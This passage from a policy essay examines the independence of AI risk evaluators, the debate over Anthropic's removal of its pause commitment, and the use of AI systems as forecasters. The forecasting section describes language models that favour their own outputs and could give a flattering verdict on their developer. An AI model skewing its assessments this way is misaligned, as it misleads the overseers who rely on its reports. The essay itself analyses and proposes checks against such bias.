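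Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

The researchers changed several things together, so their main comparison cannot show how much each one contributed. But the arithmetic of back-checks suggests why even a small sample can deter cheating. If a second team repeats one measurement in five, an auditor who falsifies ten of them has a

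1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

chance that the team will repeat at least one. A reviewer of AI risk reports has far fewer cases. With four reports a year, the same sampling rate would give only a 59% chance of repeating at least one, and someone would have to recheck about 42% of the reports to get back to 89%.

The work of Gujarat's auditors was also easier to check, because they measured quantities that instruments can record. Readings bunched just below a limit look more like misreporting than honest error. A reviewer who judges whether a model could "significantly help" an attacker, by contrast, may be biased without knowing it. A back-check can still reveal this bias if the second reviewer forms a view before seeing the first one's.

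| Gujarat's reform | AI review in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Researchers assigned auditors at random | Developers choose their reviewers, though Anthropic's Trust can refuse one |
| A central fund paid a fixed fee | Anthropic pays Accenture, and METR relies mostly on donors |
| A second team repeated random measurements | Several groups sometimes test one model, but nobody rechecks reviews at random |
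| Accurate auditors earned more | Nobody scores reviewers for accuracy |
| Auditors compared readings with numerical limits | Many thresholds depend on judgement |
| A regulator could punish polluters | Anthropic's policy is voluntary, although some laws also apply |

Reviewers of AI developers have some advantages over factory auditors. METR publishes its disagreements with developers, and its embedded team can talk to employees and follow decisions as they happen, while an auditor who visits a factory for a few days sees much less. This access makes a candid reviewer better informed, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing a lenient one.

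Random assignment would be difficult with so few qualified testers. If only three groups can examine a frontier model and one has a conflict of interest, the draw is between just two. It would still prevent the developer from asking both and hiring whichever seemed friendlier.

### Other developers and current proposals

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, describes risk assessment as a job for a company's own teams. Those teams first assess what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are good enough, and outsiders can supplement either stage "where appropriate". If the developer decides what is appropriate, it can bring in outsiders only on the easy questions.

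Anthropic and other companies have since pledged, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. In November 2026 OpenAI announced embedded assessors of its own, including Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire is assessing the main rival of one of its owners. This could make Goodfire too harsh, whereas most independence rules guard against leniency. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

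When American heart specialists write treatment guidelines, a panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. AI evaluators could similarly let an expert with a conflict of interest help design a test but not judge the result.

Several proposals would change who pays evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers contribute to a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. An evaluator could then criticise one developer without losing its whole income. The fund's managers would also need to be independent of the developers. If the developers' own association controlled the fund, evaluators would still have to please the industry as a whole, and might hesitate to conclude, for instance, that every leading company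 was testing too weakly.

Official evaluations don't depend on the developer's money. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate models, but mentions access only through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft rules specifying that this includes model weights, the systems that run the model, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. If the Commission adopted and used these rules, a developer couldn't choose its examiner or put pressure on it by withholding payment. The Commission would still need people with enough skill to use the access.

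Common methods would make it easier for one evaluator to check another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, has published guidance on best practice for outside evaluators. But in September, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Amodei now wants both auditing and embedded evaluators written into law. A law could also specify who chooses and pays the auditors and evaluators. Gujarat's experience suggests this is at least as important as requiring an audit.

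### The case for removing the duty to pause

Anthropic tried a different remedy when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this as a promise to pause even if Anthropic had to do so alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do from what it will do regardless of its rivals, and commits the company to delay only in certain situations.

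Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had described strong pressure to judge models harmless, argues that the new policy makes honesty easier. Under the old policy, people writing a risk report would constantly have had to argue either that a model was below the threshold or that the safeguards met the required standard. If they could do neither, Anthropic would have faced a pause that Karnofsky thought would be bad for both the company and the world. The new policy only requires them to describe the risk, whatever it is.

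He also doubts that the old policy worked because of the threat of a pause. In his experience, people worked on safeguards because the company had publicly set a goal and its leaders would be annoyed and embarrassed to miss it. He expects specific, achievable goals to work better, just as a runner may go faster when aiming for a personal best than for a world record. He does not believe such a policy would make any frontier developer slow down significantly on its own, so he sees little harm in admitting this.

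GovAI takes a similar view, with more reservations. It prefers honesty about a company's constraints to commitments the company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing comparable risk reports.

### The case against

A long comment beneath *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* accuses Anthropic of bad faith. The commenter had previously accused the company of breaking an earlier, vaguer assurance that it would not push forward the state of AI capabilities. Employees replied that the scaling policy, by contrast, was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The commenter recalled them saying more than a dozen times that it bound Anthropic to the mast. The policy's text had always allowed revisions, but staff had dismissed people who predicted that Anthropic would make them, so the commenter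 considered the rewrite "a meaningful breaking of a promise".

Karnofsky says that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he concedes that it was easy to think the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Despite the tone, both think that Anthropic could not have secured its models against government hackers in time, so it would have had to stop or change the rule. The commenter recalls telling people this repeatedly, and many employees replying that he must be bad at thinking about security. He mainly objects that Anthropic won trust with a promise it should have known it could not keep.

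That complaint also matters for later forecasts. If a company drops a commitment when it becomes burdensome, outsiders will discount its next one and give less weight to any declaration that a model has crossed a threshold. Staff who want more caution also can no longer point to the commitment when colleagues want to release a product. Karnofsky admits that the flexibility that lets a company do the right thing also lets it do nothing.

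When METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, it suggested that a company could continue if stopping alone would only help reckless rivals, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks that such an announcement would probably alarm nobody. Anthropic's current policy keeps part of this idea. The company must acknowledge significant risks, and its board and the Trust must approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals are dangerous anyway.

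### Honesty and restraint

Removing a penalty can make a developer both more honest and less careful. Suppose a developer builds ten models and privately thinks the chances that they have crossed a threshold are 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. If it denies a crossing that later comes to light, it loses 50 units of reputation. If it admits one, it has to pause the model, which is as bad for it as losing 30 units. The developer will therefore admit a crossing only if it thinks the chance is above 30/50, or 60%, so it reports that four models have crossed and pauses them.

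Now replace the pause with extra reporting that costs 5. The developer will admit a crossing whenever the chance is above 5/50, or 10%, so it declares nine models. If its private estimates are right, five of the ten have really crossed on average:

| Rule | Models declared | Dangerous models declared | Dangerous models the rule holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause after crossing | 4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
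| Report after crossing | 9 | 4.95 | 0 |

The public learns much more under the lighter rule, but the rule itself stops nothing. Everything then depends on what the developer chooses to do. Let k be the chance that it would really have kept its promise to pause, and v the chance that it pauses voluntarily after declaring a model under the lighter rule. The lighter rule holds back more dangerous models if

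4.95v > 3.2k, or v > 0.65k

Someone who fully trusted the old promise (k = 100%) should prefer the lighter rule only if the developer would voluntarily pause at least 65% of the time (v ≥ 65%). For someone who shares Karnofsky's doubts and puts k at 10%, the threshold for v falls to about 6.5%. Much of the dispute over the rewrite is therefore about whether Anthropic would have kept its promise.

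There is some evidence that Anthropic has become more candid since February. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the company raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" in its August risk report, citing recent security incidents involving its models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic also disclosed an 11-month gap in its safeguards and downgraded its February verdict.

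These admissions were embarrassing, but lighter penalties may not have caused them. The new policy requires Anthropic to report when its safeguards have departed from what it described before, which could have led it to disclose the gap even if the threat of a pause had remained. The security incidents also gave the company an obvious reason to raise its rating.

The same August report suggests that some of the old pressure remained. Anthropic judged that the acceleration of its research was just under the threshold, while METR thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed it. Crossing the threshold no longer required Anthropic to pause, but the company would still have faced more demanding duties and public attention shortly before its share offering.

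The evidence on restraint is also mixed. Eadicicco reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November, although its policy did not clearly require it. Karnofsky had said this kind of voluntary caution remained possible. But the old commitment covered training as well as release. Pausing general release does little to reduce the danger of automated research, which a company can carry out with models it never sells. In the same month, Amodei wrote that he still considered stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

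The Gujarat study suggests a way to avoid part of this trade-off. The researchers got honest reports by making the auditors less dependent on the plants, without abolishing the penalties for pollution. A developer could similarly keep serious consequences for crossing a threshold but let an outsider decide whether it had crossed. It could respond to weak evidence of danger with less disruptive steps, such as better logs and an outside review, and pause only if the outsider confirmed the crossing. Karnofsky's objection would still apply to the pause, since stopping alone could be unwise for one company even if the verdict were honest.

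### AI systems as forecasters

Having little at stake doesn't make people good at forecasting AI. Superforecasters, for example, underestimated its early progress. AI systems are now a plausible alternative, since by July 2026 they had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. They aren't paid and can answer thousands of questions cheaply, so an outsider could use them to check a developer's forecasts every week.

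Averaging several models may help less than averaging several people. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger et al., 2024) compared 12 language models' forecasts on 31 yes-or-no questions with those of 925 people in a forecasting tournament. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. But the models' average probability for "yes" was significantly above 50%, while the actual answers were split almost evenly. Adding more models with the same lean would not have corrected this error. Current models are much better, but they could still share other errors.

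Choosing models from different companies may not solve this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

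One error they might share is expecting scientific advances too late. Models learn from text written before the latest breakthroughs, including many careful forecasts that predicted far slower progress than what occurred. A model trained on the consensus of 2024 would have predicted that AI was decades away from solving a famous mathematics problem. Access to recent news should help, but a forecaster who reads it can still start from an outdated idea of how fast science advances.

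AI forecasters may not be neutral either. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that language models rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. Favouring one's own writing is different from favouring one's developer, but a company shapes its model's opinions during training and could unintentionally give it a flattering view of the company. If Claude forecast when Anthropic would cross a threshold, critics would be right to ask for a check on that forecast.

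Such a check is easier with a model than with a person. A tester can give the model the same evidence twice, changing only the developer's name, whereas a human expert would remember the first version when reading the second. If the model gives its own developer a 20% chance of crossing the threshold within a year and an otherwise identical rival 35%, the 15-point gap is a direct sign of favouritism. The model might still recognise its developer from other details, so the tester would have to disguise those too.

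A developer could also ask a forecasting model the same question in many different ways and publish the most convenient answer. To prevent this, an outside reviewer could choose the model, fix the wording in advance, and publish every run. The model would also need the evidence that developers keep secret. Embedded evaluators could run an open model on a secure computer inside the company, give it the unredacted material, and publish only the probability it produces.
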